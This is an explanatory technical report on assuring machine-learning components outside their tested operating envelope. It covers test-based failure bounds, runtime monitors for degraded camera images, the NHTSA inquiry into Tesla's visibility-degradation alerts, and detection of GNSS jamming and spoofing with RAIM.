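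Bishop and Povyakalo analyse a case where testers have a little evidence about a condition instead of none. A system passes 3,000 tests, only six of which belong to one rare class of events. If that class makes up 0.2% of actual use, as it did in the tests, the bound on the failure probability is 0.001. If its share rises to 10.2%, the bound rises to 0.040. A system that failed 39% of the time in that class would still have a 5% chance of passing all six tests, and 10.2% of 39% is about 4%. Their simpler approximate formula gives 5.1%, which is equivalent to counting only 59 of the 3,000 tests.

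A fairly small number of extra tests can fix this if the testers know where to add them. With 300 more passes in the rare class, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of any one class increases the bound by at most a factor of 2.3. With 300 more passes in each of the five classes, the original bound still holds after any such shift.

For the drone, their formula implies that 60 good landings in the fog would bring the overall bound back to about one in 1,000, because 60 is 2% of 3,000. But that bound is an average over all flights. For a flight already in the fog, 60 good landings give a bound of 3/60, or 5%.

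### Grounds for extending the evidence

The fourth premise, that nothing justifies the extension, is sometimes wrong, because physics can justify it. Wind force on the drone grows roughly with the square of the wind speed, so a steady wind of 12 m/s pushes about 44% harder than one of 10 m/s. If the motors used only half of their available sideways thrust at 10 m/s, they would need about 72% of it at 12 m/s. The maker then has good reason to expect the drone to hold its position, even though it has never flown in such a wind.

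Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, observe that n hours of testing without a failure, with no other information, give only about even odds of another n hours without one. Airliners need a catastrophic failure rate of no more than about one in a billion flight hours, which would take a billion hours, or about 115,000 years, to show by tests alone. Engineers can justify so low a rate because they understand almost completely how the critical parts work and use tests to add to that understanding.

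Bloomfield and Rushby think such understanding is infeasible for machine learning. Training adjusts up to billions of numbers in a model until it does well on its examples, and developers hope it will also do well on similar cases. So although the physics of wind can extend the claim about the flight controls to stronger wind, no comparable theory extends the claim about the camera software to a sharpness score of 0.04. The drone needs both the flight controls and the camera software to land safely, and stronger wind also shakes the camera.

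A critic could reply that performance usually falls off gradually, so a landing at 0.09 should be almost as safe as one at 0.1. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) similarly assumes that a vehicle that passes one test will, with high probability, pass others that are close enough to it, which keeps the number of tests manageable. The harder the test, the smaller the surrounding region that the pass is assumed to cover.

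Assuming that performance changes gradually is reasonable for small steps, but it helps least at the edge of the envelope, where the tests tend to be hardest and each pass covers the smallest region. The maker also has to show that the change is gradual. A satellite receiver can track a weakening signal well and then lose it altogether, and the drone's software copes with most paving but fails on one striped pattern.

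Designs also have safety margins. The drone's developers may have trained the landing software on pictures with scores down to 0.05, as EASA's approach permits, although the drone's limit is 0.1. A documented margin is evidence that can support a claim somewhat beyond the tests. But the maker needs to know what the margin is for and how much of it remains. One defeater in Gohar and colleagues' collection is that the figures behind a drone's maximum wind speed ignore the ageing of its airframe. On an old drone, wear may already have used up the margin the maker was counting on for stronger wind.

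Evidence from one setting can sometimes partly count in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has operated in a city in winter without failure and then operates there in summer. In the example, 14% of winter scenarios are adverse and 9% of summer ones, so an assessor is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer. The paper then calculates the lowest confidence compatible with this judgement and the other starting assumptions.

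With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter evidence, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9%. They are worth roughly 120 summer scenarios, and further winter evidence adds less and less. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies similar reasoning to a car that moves from one city to another with similar roads.

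Both calculations require good grounds for believing that the new conditions are no worse than the tested ones. A drone that leaves its envelope usually meets worse conditions, such as thicker fog or stronger jamming, and the earlier flights then earn no credit on that basis. The method would suit a drone tested in winter and then flown in a summer with clearer air.

The last objection is that the boundary is partly a convention. The maker probably chose 0.1 because it is a round number, and nothing in the software changes at that score. Gohar and colleagues criticise this sort of false precision, such as calling a flight safe because the forecast gusts are 17.9 m/s and the limit is 18. Engineers also draw boundaries for their own convenience. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes "viability domains", regions of operation in which a system stays safe.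 In a nuclear plant, these are limits on quantities such as pressure and temperature, which engineers use so that they don't have to sense the core in detail.

The tests don't support a landing at a score of 0.04, even if the maker set the line where it is because the number was round. The objection is right about scores close to the line, since the evidence for a landing at 0.101 is hardly better than for one at 0.099. Operators need a line to act consistently, and a maker who finds it too strict can test at lower scores and move it.

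### Whether a conditional claim can be withdrawn

Another objection is that even if all the premises are true, there is nothing to withdraw. The maker's claim covers only flights inside the envelope, and the 3,000 landings support it as well as before. On this view, the claim merely stops applying when conditions go outside the envelope.

There are good reasons to make a safety case's top-level claim conditional on the environment. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that safety makes sense only in relation to an environment, because that is where the harm would occur. For this reason, they note, the US aviation regulator certifies whole aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular aircraft.

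But the dispatcher has to decide about one drone, and relies on the claim that this flight is safe now. That follows from the conditional claim only if the flight is inside the envelope. When the sharpness score falls to 0.04, the flight is outside the envelope, and the claim that it is safe loses its support. The dispatcher withdraws that claim, and the maker can leave the safety case unchanged.

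Pollock draws the same distinction in *Probable Probabilities*. Someone deciding whether to trust a car's door locks wants to know how likely the locks on that car are to be defective, and uses the model's general defect rate only to estimate this. The usual method is to take the rate for the narrowest group that includes the car and has a known rate. An owner who learns that the car came from a factory with a bad record should switch to that factory's rate.

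Before the fog, the narrowest such group for the drone's flight was flights inside the envelope, with a bound of one in 1,000. Now the flight belongs to the group of landings at a score of 0.04, which has no rate. The dispatcher could use a broader group, such as all deliveries that year, but that would ignore the score, which is the most important fact about this flight.

The state of the camera picture is known only from the images that arrive during the flight, so a person or system has to check throughout that the drone is still inside the tested envelope.

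## Detecting degraded sensors from their own data

A runtime monitor checks during operation whether stated conditions still hold. On the delivery drone, it would be a program that runs alongside the landing software and uses telemetry, the readings from sensors and receivers, including readings about their own condition. It can compare a direct reading with a limit, measure the quality of the camera image, look for disagreement between sources that should agree, or calculate how far an input lies from the training data.

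### Direct readings

A direct-reading monitor converts a measured quantity into the same terms as the envelope, which may require a second data source, and compares it with the limits. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes such a monitor for the German Aerospace Center's person detector, whose envelope covered heights of 20 to 50 metres above the ground. Satellite navigation gives height above a smooth mathematical model of the Earth, so the monitor looks up the terrain height on a map and subtracts it. If the drone is at 140 metres on that scale and the terrain below is at 100, the drone is 40 metres above the ground and within the limits. Any error in the map or the satellite reading carries over into the calculated height.

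Some conditions have no sensor to measure them. The trial's designers wanted a plain, uniform background, but no instrument on the drone measured this. They instead used a geofence, a virtual boundary around an area of the airfield where they could assume such a background. That assumption no longer holds if, for example, somebody parks a lorry inside the boundary.

A camera also reports settings such as exposure time and gain (how much it amplifies the signal). Both tend to rise as the light fades, and high gain amplifies the noise along with the picture.

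Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that engineers can verify and certify monitors that apply fixed rules like these. But readings of height, speed and daylight describe the flight, not the data that reaches the landing software, so a drone with mud on its lens can pass every check.

### Measures of the picture

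A monitor can detect mud on the lens from the picture itself. Torens and colleagues interviewed experts on machine perception and chose four measures. Three of them start from a greyscale version of the picture, in which each pixel has a value from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and all four end as a number between 0 and 1:

- Brightness is the average pixel value divided by 255. A very low figure suggests underexposure and a very high one overexposure.
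- Saturation is the average strength of the colours. Haze washes colours out and lowers it.
- Entropy measures how varied the grey levels are, and stands in for contrast.
- The edge measure is the share of pixels that differ sharply from their neighbours.

For entropy, the monitor counts what share p(i) of the pixels has each grey level i, and then calculates:

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

H ranges from 0, when every pixel has the same value, to 8, when all 256 levels are equally common, so the monitor divides it by 8 to get a score between 0 and 1. A foggy picture uses only a narrow band of greys, so it scores low.

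The edge measure uses a Laplace filter, which compares each pixel with those around it. Suppose a white landing mat with a grey level of 200 lies on dark paving with a level of 50. In a sharp picture, the level jumps by 150 from one pixel to the next, and the simplest version of the filter gives 150 there. If blur spreads the same change evenly over 30 pixels, each step is 5 and the filter gives at most 5. Torens and colleagues count a pixel as part of an edge when the filter gives at least 25, so the blurred border disappears from the count. The delivery drone's sharpness score could work the same way.

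Noise has the opposite effect, because it also makes neighbouring pixels differ. On a blank grey wall, random noise with a standard deviation of 10 grey levels would push more than a quarter of the pixels past 25. The picture would contain no detail, but its score would be above 0.25 and pass the drone's lower limit of 0.1. Noise could therefore hide the loss of detail in thick fog at dusk. The maker also needs an upper limit on the edge measure, or a separate measure of noise, such as the variation between successive pictures while the drone hovers.

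### Disagreement between sources

Another way to find a degraded sensor is to compare its output with what other sources predict. The drone could do this between one picture and the next:

1. The motion sensors measure how far the drone has moved and turned.
2. The monitor uses this to predict that the landing spot will appear 12 pixels lower in the next picture.
3. The camera software reports that the spot has moved down by 60 pixels, which is 48 more than predicted.
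4. The monitor divides this difference by its usual size. If the standard deviation on test flights was 4 pixels, the difference is 12 standard deviations, far too many to be chance.

A disagreement between the camera and a motion sensor shows that something is wrong, but not what. The camera software may have switched to another patch of paving, or the motion sensor may have failed. A third source that agrees with one of the two usually identifies the faulty one. Agreement is weaker evidence when one cause can affect both sources, as when two cameras are pointed into the same fog. A radar and a camera are a better pair because fog affects radar much less.

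Dario and colleagues note that computer vision often has no straightforward alternative to a neural network, which leaves the monitor with nothing to compare the network with. The monitor can partly make up for this by comparing the network's current output with its output a moment earlier. People do not vanish between one picture and the next, so detections that flicker or change label are a warning sign. The test car in Tempe showed this pattern when its software kept reclassifying the pedestrian. The check fails when a network misses the same person in every picture, because its output is then consistent.

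### Distance from the training data

An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data used to train a learned component. To detect such inputs, Torens and colleagues calculate the four image measures for every training picture. They fit a curve to the values of each measure and mark the extremes, where there were too few pictures to trust the network. The monitor can then flag any new picture with a value at those extremes.

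Taking each measure alone misses unusual combinations, just as separate limits on wind and sharpness missed the delivery in windblown drizzle. Torens and colleagues therefore also use the Mahalanobis distance, which combines all the measures in one number:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of measures for the new picture and μ is the list of their averages over the training pictures. The covariance matrix Σ records how widely each measure varies and which measures rise and fall together. The T turns a column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication works. The formula measures how far the picture is from the average, in units of the usual spread. The distance is larger for combinations of measures that were rarer in training.

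Suppose the delivery drone's training pictures have an average brightness of 0.5 and an average sharpness of 0.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two measures have a correlation of 0.8, because the brighter pictures were usually the sharper ones. Two new pictures arrive:

| Picture | Brightness | Sharpness | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear garden in sunshine | 0.65 | 0.55 | 1.6 |
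| Dirty lens in sunshine | 0.65 | 0.25 | 4.7 |

Each value is 1.5 standard deviations from its average, so neither checks on single measures nor straight-line distance would distinguish the two pictures. By Mahalanobis distance, the dirty-lens picture is three times as far from the average as the clear garden, because bright pictures were seldom blurred in training. If the measures followed a bell curve, about 29% of training pictures would be further from the average by Mahalanobis distance than the clear garden, but only about one in 77,000 would be further than the dirty-lens picture.

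The method works best when the training data form a single cluster around their average. If half the pictures showed dark lawns and half showed pale gravel, the average would lie between the two groups, where there were hardly any pictures. An odd picture in that gap would be measured as close to the average. To avoid this, the maker could calculate a separate distance to each group. Someone also has to choose a cutoff, and a stricter one leaves the drone without usable detections more often.

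### A flight trial with tape on the lens

Torens and colleagues tested these ideas in October 2022 at an airfield near Cochstedt in Germany, and published the full results in 2025. Their project was about air taxis, which must not land while people are on the landing pad. For the tests, they used a six-rotor drone in place of an air taxi, and mannequins for the people. The drone carried a downward-facing camera and a neural network trained to find people in aerial pictures.

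The network's ODD covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 m/s and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. The team flew the drone 12 times along the same waypoints. On six flights they deliberately broke at least one limit, for example by flying at 80 metres or 15 m/s, or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. The camera recorded 6,993 images, and the team labelled a random 587 by hand to check the network's detections.

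They scored the network on precision, the share of its detections that were real mannequins, and recall, the share of mannequins it found. A detection counted as correct if the overlap between the network's box and the hand-drawn one was at least half the area the two boxes covered together.

| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Only those inside the ODD | 0.96 | 0.87 |

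The 587 images contained 684 mannequins, counting each appearance separately. With a recall of 0.51, the network found about 350 of them and missed about 335. Its precision was 0.74, so it also reported about 120 that were not there. Even inside the ODD, it missed 13 in every 100 mannequins.

For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a faulty sensor. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 m/s with the camera pointing straight down, well within all three limits. Brightness, saturation and entropy were about the same as on the flights without tape. Only the edge measure separated the blurred images from the clear ones. Its highest value with tape was 0.01, and its lowest without tape was 0.1. A monitor without the edge measure would probably have classified the taped camera as normal.

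The trial is good evidence that the limits mattered for this network. However, the improvement in the scores comes from discarding images rather than from a better network, and its size depends on how many bad flights the team chose to include. If the team had flown at 80 metres more often, the scores for all flights would probably have been worse and the improvement larger. Discarding images also leaves a drone outside the limits with no detections it can use.

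All the flights took place at one airfield in good daylight, over plain ground. Images from the same flight resemble each other, so the 587 images provide less evidence than 587 independent tests would. The tape result covers one heavy kind of blur, and the team analysed it after the flight. A thin film of dirt might score between 0.01 and 0.1, where the trial has no data.

The monitor was also not connected to the autopilot. In the team's design, a person on the ground sees the camera image, the detections and a warning light, and decides whether to abort the landing. The trial therefore did not test whether the drone would react correctly to an alarm.

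### Unusual inputs and dangerous ones

An unusual picture does not always lead to a wrong result. A garden covered in fallen cherry blossom might have a brightness and saturation found nowhere in the training data, and the landing software might still find the spot. Conversely, the striped paving that makes the software fail may have ordinary values on all four measures. Attackers can also make a network fail by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice.

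Dario and colleagues measured how far these two properties come apart. They trained a network to find runways in computer-generated pictures of landing approaches, and tested it on 2,212 such pictures of 79 other runways. They counted a picture as an error if the network missed the runway or reported one in the wrong place, and compared three monitors:

- An ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the limits for a normal approach.
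- An out-of-distribution monitor used the four image measures from the German trial, one at a time.
- An "out-of-model-scope" monitor looked inside the network. It recorded the range of certain internal values when the network was right in training, and rejected results with values outside those ranges.

The results below are per 1,000 pictures:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
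|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 |
| Position and attitude | 46 | 156 | 159 |
| Image measures | 41 | 161 | 150 |
| Internal values | 40 | 162 | 66 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the three monitors complement each other, because together they catch nearly as many errors as the sum of their separate totals. In every 1,000 pictures, they catch 97 errors, about half of all errors, but they reject 408 pictures to do so. Rejecting 408 at random would have caught about 82. Of the pictures they accept, 17.7% still produce errors, compared with 20.2% with no monitor. The internal-values monitor is the most selective, catching about twice as many errors as rejecting the same number of pictures at random would. The other two do only slightly better than chance on these mostly ordinary pictures.

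The out-of-distribution monitor did far better when Dario and colleagues degraded the pictures. They added five kinds of damage at three strengths each, without changing the recorded position and attitude, so the ODD monitor could not have detected any of it. Four of the 15 cases show the range of results, again per 1,000 pictures:

| Damage | Errors by the network | Caught by image measures | Caught by internal values | Correct results rejected by image measures |
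|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong random noise | 816 | 816 | 47 | 184 |
| Medium defocus | 421 | 421 | 94 | 579 |
| Strong fog | 293 | 281 | 80 | 666 |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 386 | 60 | 62 | 134 |

With strong noise, the image measures caught every error by rejecting every picture. The internal values caught fewer than 6% of the errors. Dario and colleagues think monitors that use internal values are more sensitive to damage because they depend on the network that the damage affects. They recommend checking the image measures before the network runs and the internal values afterwards.

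The fog pictures were unusual but mostly harmless. The monitor rejected 947 in every 1,000, although the network had handled 666 of those correctly. Medium-strength frosted-glass blur nearly doubled the network's errors, from 202 to 386, but the monitor rejected only 194 pictures in 1,000, almost the same as the 191 it rejected when the pictures were undamaged.

Dario and colleagues count the 666 correct fog results as a drawback. For a safety case, however, if no test covers such fog, the monitor is right to raise an alarm even when the network happens to find the runway, because nobody on board can tell which results are correct. Still, an aircraft that rejects four pictures in ten on ordinary approaches is hard to operate, and Dario and colleagues themselves judge the monitors' current effect on availability too great for safety-critical use.

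Their figures are for individual pictures. On a real approach the next picture arrives a fraction of a second later, so scattered rejections would matter much less than a long unbroken run of them. The pictures were also synthetic, and real fog and dirt may affect the network and the monitors differently.

### Tesla's degradation detection

Cars on public roads already use monitors of this kind, and the inquiry into Tesla's cars concerns one that may have failed. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver must supervise it throughout and take over when necessary, including when a camera is blinded. A timely warning helps the driver do that.

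In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It introduced a system to detect when the cameras could no longer see well enough. Removing radar also left the software without an independent source to compare with the cameras.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, opened the inquiry *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one crash, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. The inquiry initially covered about 2.4 million cars.

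In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its Tesla investigation to an engineering analysis, which KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives the number of cars under investigation as 3,203,754 and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, with six more incidents under review.

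NHTSA found that, in the crashes it examined, the system had not detected common conditions that impaired the cameras, or had given no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA learned of further crashes in similar surroundings from Tesla's responses, where the system did not detect the problem or warned too late for the driver to react. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

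A late alert can be almost as bad as none. A car at 30 m/s (about 67 mph) travels 45 metres during a driver's 1.5-second reaction time and another 64 metres while braking to a stop at 7 m/s². The alert therefore has to come at least 109 metres before the obstacle, or about 3.6 seconds away at full speed. A driver who has been relying on the system may need longer to react.

Measures averaged over the whole picture may miss glare. Suppose a low sun turns 4% of the picture white, raising the brightness of those pixels from 0.5 to 1. The average rises by only 0.02, but the white patch may cover the car ahead. To detect it, a monitor would have to check small regions of the picture, especially the road in front, which gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. NHTSA has not established whether Tesla's system missed the glare for this reason.

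Tesla started developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis is that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. According to NHTSA, Tesla has also said publicly that "direct photon-counting", a new way of reading the cameras, eliminates the degradation caused by glare. When NHTSA upgraded its inquiry, it did not know when Tesla had released the detection update or which cars had it.

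The nine crashes do not show how often the monitor fails, because that rate also depends on how often the cameras were impaired, including times when the system gave a good warning or the driver slowed down. NHTSA believes the count may also be missing crashes, because limitations in Tesla's data prevented a uniform search.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July, asks which conditions the system cannot recognise, how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view and the alert, and how many true and false alarms Tesla recorded in testing. It also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false alarms and how those changes affected the number of missed detections. Two of the components in question have training datasets, which suggests that the monitor is partly a learned system. If so, it too can encounter fog or dust unlike anything in its training data.

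In its letter, NHTSA asks why Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. The agency says the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It also cites a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and asks whether this is accurate. Taken literally, that claim sets no limits on operating conditions, so no camera reading could show that a car had exceeded them.

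NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) records that on 6 August the agency gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 questions. The eight include those on the details of each crash, how the driver alerts were designed and how false alarms were reduced. The engineering analysis was still open at that date.

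## Detecting jamming and spoofing

The delivery drone's satellite receiver calculates a position and reports several readings about the signals. Jamming disturbs these readings in recognisable ways. Spoofing may leave them looking normal, and then only a comparison with another source can reveal it.

### What the receiver reports

Four readings show how well the receiver is picking out the satellites' known patterns from the noise:

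- **Signal strength relative to noise**, written C/N₀, is the dB-Hz figure in the drone's fourth limit. Jamming adds noise, so the figure drops for many satellites at once.
- **Automatic gain** is the setting of an amplifier that keeps the incoming power at a level the electronics can handle. Jamming adds power, so the gain drops.
- **The number of satellites tracked** falls as the weakest signals disappear.
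- **Loss of lock** means that the receiver can no longer follow a satellite's pattern. If it loses too many, it has no position.

In *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers*, Kriezis, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how jamming affects signals from GPS and other satellite-navigation systems (GNSS). Once jamming exceeds the background noise, each extra decibel of received power lowers signal quality (C/N₀) by about one decibel. If the drone's C/N₀ is normally 44 dB-Hz, it reaches its limit of 35 dB-Hz when the noise has risen by 9 dB, or about eightfold.

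Neither C/N₀ nor gain is conclusive alone, because buildings and reflections also lower C/N₀, and heat and strong transmitters on neighbouring frequencies also change the gain.

In *GNSS Jamming Detection with Automatic Gain Control (AGC) and Carrier-to-Noise Ratio Density*, Kazim, Darwich and Marais (2026) compared the two readings for use on trains. They replayed signals from a French railway line into a commercial receiver and added seven 30-second bursts of jamming, each 5 dB stronger than the last. The gain monitor flagged all seven. The C/N₀ monitor missed the two weakest. It also had a false-alarm rate of 23%, probably because the receiver needed time to settle after each burst.

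The trial by Kazim and colleagues used one kind of jamming and did not account for temperature. They also scored both monitors against the gain readings, so the gain monitor's 100% detection rate means little, although it did respond to every burst. During the strongest burst, the receiver seems to have lost every satellite, which left a gap in the data. A monitor therefore has to raise an alarm when readings are missing.

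### Telling spoofing from jamming

False satellite signals add power, as jamming does, but the receiver accepts them as signal, so C/N₀ need not fall. A monitor can use this difference. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey, calls the combination of gain and C/N₀ perhaps the most common approach to detecting spoofing on smartphones. On the drone, the readings might look like this:

| Reading | Normal | Jamming | Crude spoofing | Careful spoofing |
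|---|---|---|---|---|
| C/N₀ | 44 dB-Hz | 32 dB-Hz | 47 dB-Hz | 44 dB-Hz |
| Change in gain | None | −12 dB | −8 dB | Almost none |
| Satellites tracked | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Lock | Steady | Intermittent | Lost briefly, then steady | Steady |

Ramsey Faragher, director of the Royal Institute of Navigation, explains in Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind* that receivers in regions of heavy interference typically lose the true signals first and then lock on to false ones. A brief outage that ends with a sudden strong position fix is therefore a possible sign of spoofing.

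Kriezis and colleagues tested a monitor of this kind at Jammertest, an annual outdoor event in Norway with controlled interference. They used receivers costing less than $400 and measured incoming power more directly than by inferring it from the receiver's gain. The monitor raised an alarm when power rose 1.92 dB above normal, a threshold they had chosen in California to give about one false alarm every 12 days.

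During spoofing, the monitor detected interference at least 99.7% of the time, but it was much worse at identifying the cause. With a correction satellite that stays at a fixed point in the sky, it labelled spoofing correctly 53% to 67% of the time. With ordinary GPS satellites, it almost never did, partly because their signal strength varies so much as they cross the sky. One receiver also labelled about half of certain types of jamming as spoofing.

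Some of the wrong labels are understandable, because in two of the seven spoofing tests the receiver in the main example never tracked the false signals, which then acted only as noise. For an exit, the label matters less than the alarm, since jamming and spoofing both put the drone outside its tested envelope. But the spoofing in Norway was strong enough to raise the received power, so the high detection rate does not carry over to weaker false signals. Kriezis and colleagues acknowledge that a spoofer can also keep C/N₀ at its normal value.

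### Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring

Aviation has an established way of withdrawing trust in a satellite position automatically. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM, checks the satellites against one another and works out how large an error could have escaped the check. It has six steps:

1. **Redundant satellites.** The receiver has four unknowns, namely three coordinates and the error of its own clock, so it needs four satellites. According to Garmin's *What Is RAIM and How Does It Affect Approach Operations?*, RAIM needs a fifth to check the others and a sixth to remove a faulty one.
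2. **Residual test.** The receiver finds the best-fitting position and calculates how far each satellite should be from it. The residuals are the differences between these distances and the measured ones. The receiver divides each residual by its usual spread, then squares and adds them. With nine satellites, five measurements are spare and the sum averages 5. Ordinary noise takes it above 30.9 only about once in 100,000 tests, so a larger sum points to a fault.
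3. **Exclusion.** If the test fails, the receiver can drop the satellite with the largest residual and try again. *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026), a design for city streets, stops after two exclusions, or earlier if no spare measurement would remain.
4. **Protection level.** A fault may be too small to fail the test. The receiver therefore calculates a distance that the position error will exceed only with a very small, stated probability, even with such a fault present.
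5. **Alert limit.** This is the largest error the operation can tolerate. If the protection level is above it, the receiver declares the position unavailable for that operation.
6. **Time to alert.** This is the longest delay allowed between the error becoming too large and the warning.

*Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter, gives the requirements for satellite-guided approaches down to 200 feet. The alert limits are 40 metres horizontally and 35 metres vertically. The chance that the error exceeds either limit without a warning within six seconds must be below two in ten million per approach. The RAIM in today's aircraft supports only horizontal guidance, and the advanced version would add vertical guidance.

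### When the protection level rises to 70 metres

Suppose the drone's receiver uses RAIM, and the camera can find the landing spot from anywhere within 40 metres of it. The horizontal alert limit is then 40 metres.

One way to calculate the protection level is to compare the position from all the satellites with the position after leaving one out. If the omitted satellite is the faulty one, the second position is still sound. Its error is then at most K × σ, where σ is its standard deviation and K is a multiplier that reflects how rarely a larger error may occur. The receiver has also checked that the two positions are no more than a distance T apart. The error of the first position is therefore at most:

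protection level = T + K × σ

The receiver repeats this for every satellite and keeps the largest result. At first it tracks ten satellites. With T at 10 metres, σ at 3 metres and K at 5, the protection level is 10 + 5 × 3 = 25 metres, and the position is available.

Jamming then drowns out the signals from four satellites low in the sky. The other six are close together overhead, and leaving out one of them makes the position much less certain. T rises to 30 metres and σ to 8 metres, so the protection level is 30 + 5 × 8 = 70 metres. This exceeds the 40-metre limit, so the receiver declares the position unavailable.

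The true error may be only 3 metres. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011) explains that the decision depends on the bound because nobody can know the actual error in flight. With a bound of 70 metres, the receiver cannot rule out an error between 40 and 70 metres to the required probability. This is an undercutting defeater in Pollock's sense. The Wise Pilot's *RAIM Prediction* describes the corresponding cockpit message for too few satellites, which means that the position may be acceptable but its integrity "cannot be determined". A failed residual test is closer to a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence that a measurement is wrong.

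A protection level of 70 metres would be acceptable in other phases of flight. Garmin gives limits of two nautical miles en route and 0.3 nautical miles (about 556 metres) on a less precise type of approach. The receiver withdraws the position only from operations that need a tighter limit.

The time to alert has to suit the vehicle too. At 10 m/s, the drone would travel 60 metres in the six seconds allowed for an alert during an airliner's approach, so it would need a quicker warning.

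The method also works outside satellite navigation. Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, apply it to a neural network that finds the corners of a runway in a camera image. The four corners give eight pixel coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves two spare measurements for the test. They warn that an overly cautious protection level makes a system unavailable more often than safety requires.

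### False signals that agree with one another

RAIM tests whether the measurements agree, not whether they are genuine. *Advanced RAIM* explains the test with two measurements of a single coordinate, each with a standard deviation of 1. If they read 0 and 10, the estimate is their average, 5. Their difference has a standard deviation of √2, so a difference of 10 is about seven standard deviations and the test fails. If both read 10 when the true value is 0, their difference is zero and the test passes, although the estimate is wrong by 10.

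When false signals all match the same wrong position, the residuals stay small, and the protection level may remain at 25 metres while the drone is 500 metres from where the receiver reports it to be.

The protection level calculation also uses the probability of each kind of fault. According to *Advanced RAIM*, aviation can neglect faults that affect several satellite systems at once, because they are so unlikely. This assumption is reasonable for broken clocks and bad software on satellites, but a spoofer can imitate several systems at once.

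Baweja (2026), in *A Conditional Timing Protection Level*, analysed a recording from Jammertest in which false signals gradually shifted a high-precision receiver's clock. The clock ended up 1.01 milliseconds wrong, while the receiver reported an accuracy of 51 nanoseconds or better. Radio waves travel about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so every measured distance shifted by roughly that much. Because the distances all shifted together, the change was absorbed into the receiver's clock estimate, and its reported position stayed almost the same. Ordinary receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) looks for disagreement among the measured distances, so it could not detect the shift.

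Another check did reveal the attack. Baweja calculated the clock error from each satellite separately and compared the results, which normally agreed to about 22 nanoseconds. During the attack, the transmitter did not synchronise the false signals perfectly, so the disagreement passed an alarm level of 110 nanoseconds about four minutes before they took full control. This result comes from one recording, analysed afterwards, and a more precise transmitter would produce less disagreement.

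### Checks against other sources

The drone's inertial sensors, which measure its motion, need no radio signal and can expose a sudden false change in the satellite position, but only until their errors build up. If an accelerometer reads 0.01 m/s² too high, the error in the calculated position is ½ × 0.01 × t², where t is the time in seconds. That gives 0.5 metres after ten seconds, 18 metres after one minute and 450 metres after five. A 100-metre jump in the satellite position within a second is therefore easy to detect, but a drift of five metres in the first minute could just as well be the accelerometer's error.

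Many navigation systems also use satellite positions to correct the inertial sensors. If a false satellite position drifts slowly enough, it corrupts the inertial reference too, and the two continue to agree.

*GNSS Spoofing Detection in TDD Networks* (2026) reports how well a detector handled a similar problem in mobile-phone networks, which get their time from satellites. When false signals shifted the time by at least 0.5 nanoseconds per second, the detector caught more than 95% of attacks within five minutes. Its false-positive rate was 0.8% to 0.9%. At 0.1 nanoseconds per second, the total shift after five minutes was 30 nanoseconds, barely above the noise, and the detector was unlikely to catch the attack.

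Comparing signals at two or more antennas can show whether they arrive from across the sky, as real satellite signals do, or all from the direction of one transmitter. Reflections from buildings can blur the result, and a spoofer may use more than one transmitter. For antennas that suppress interference, *GNSS RFI* (Murphy, 2026), a presentation by a Boeing engineer, lists protecting integrity while the antenna is active as a major issue for standards writers.

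Authentication uses cryptography to check where the data came from. Galileo, the European satellite system, has offered this since 2025, according to Hunt's *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*. The check shows whether someone has altered the data, but does not prove that the signal came straight from the satellite. A rebroadcast of real signals contains genuine data that arrive late, and the trial by Kriezis and colleagues used this kind of spoofing.

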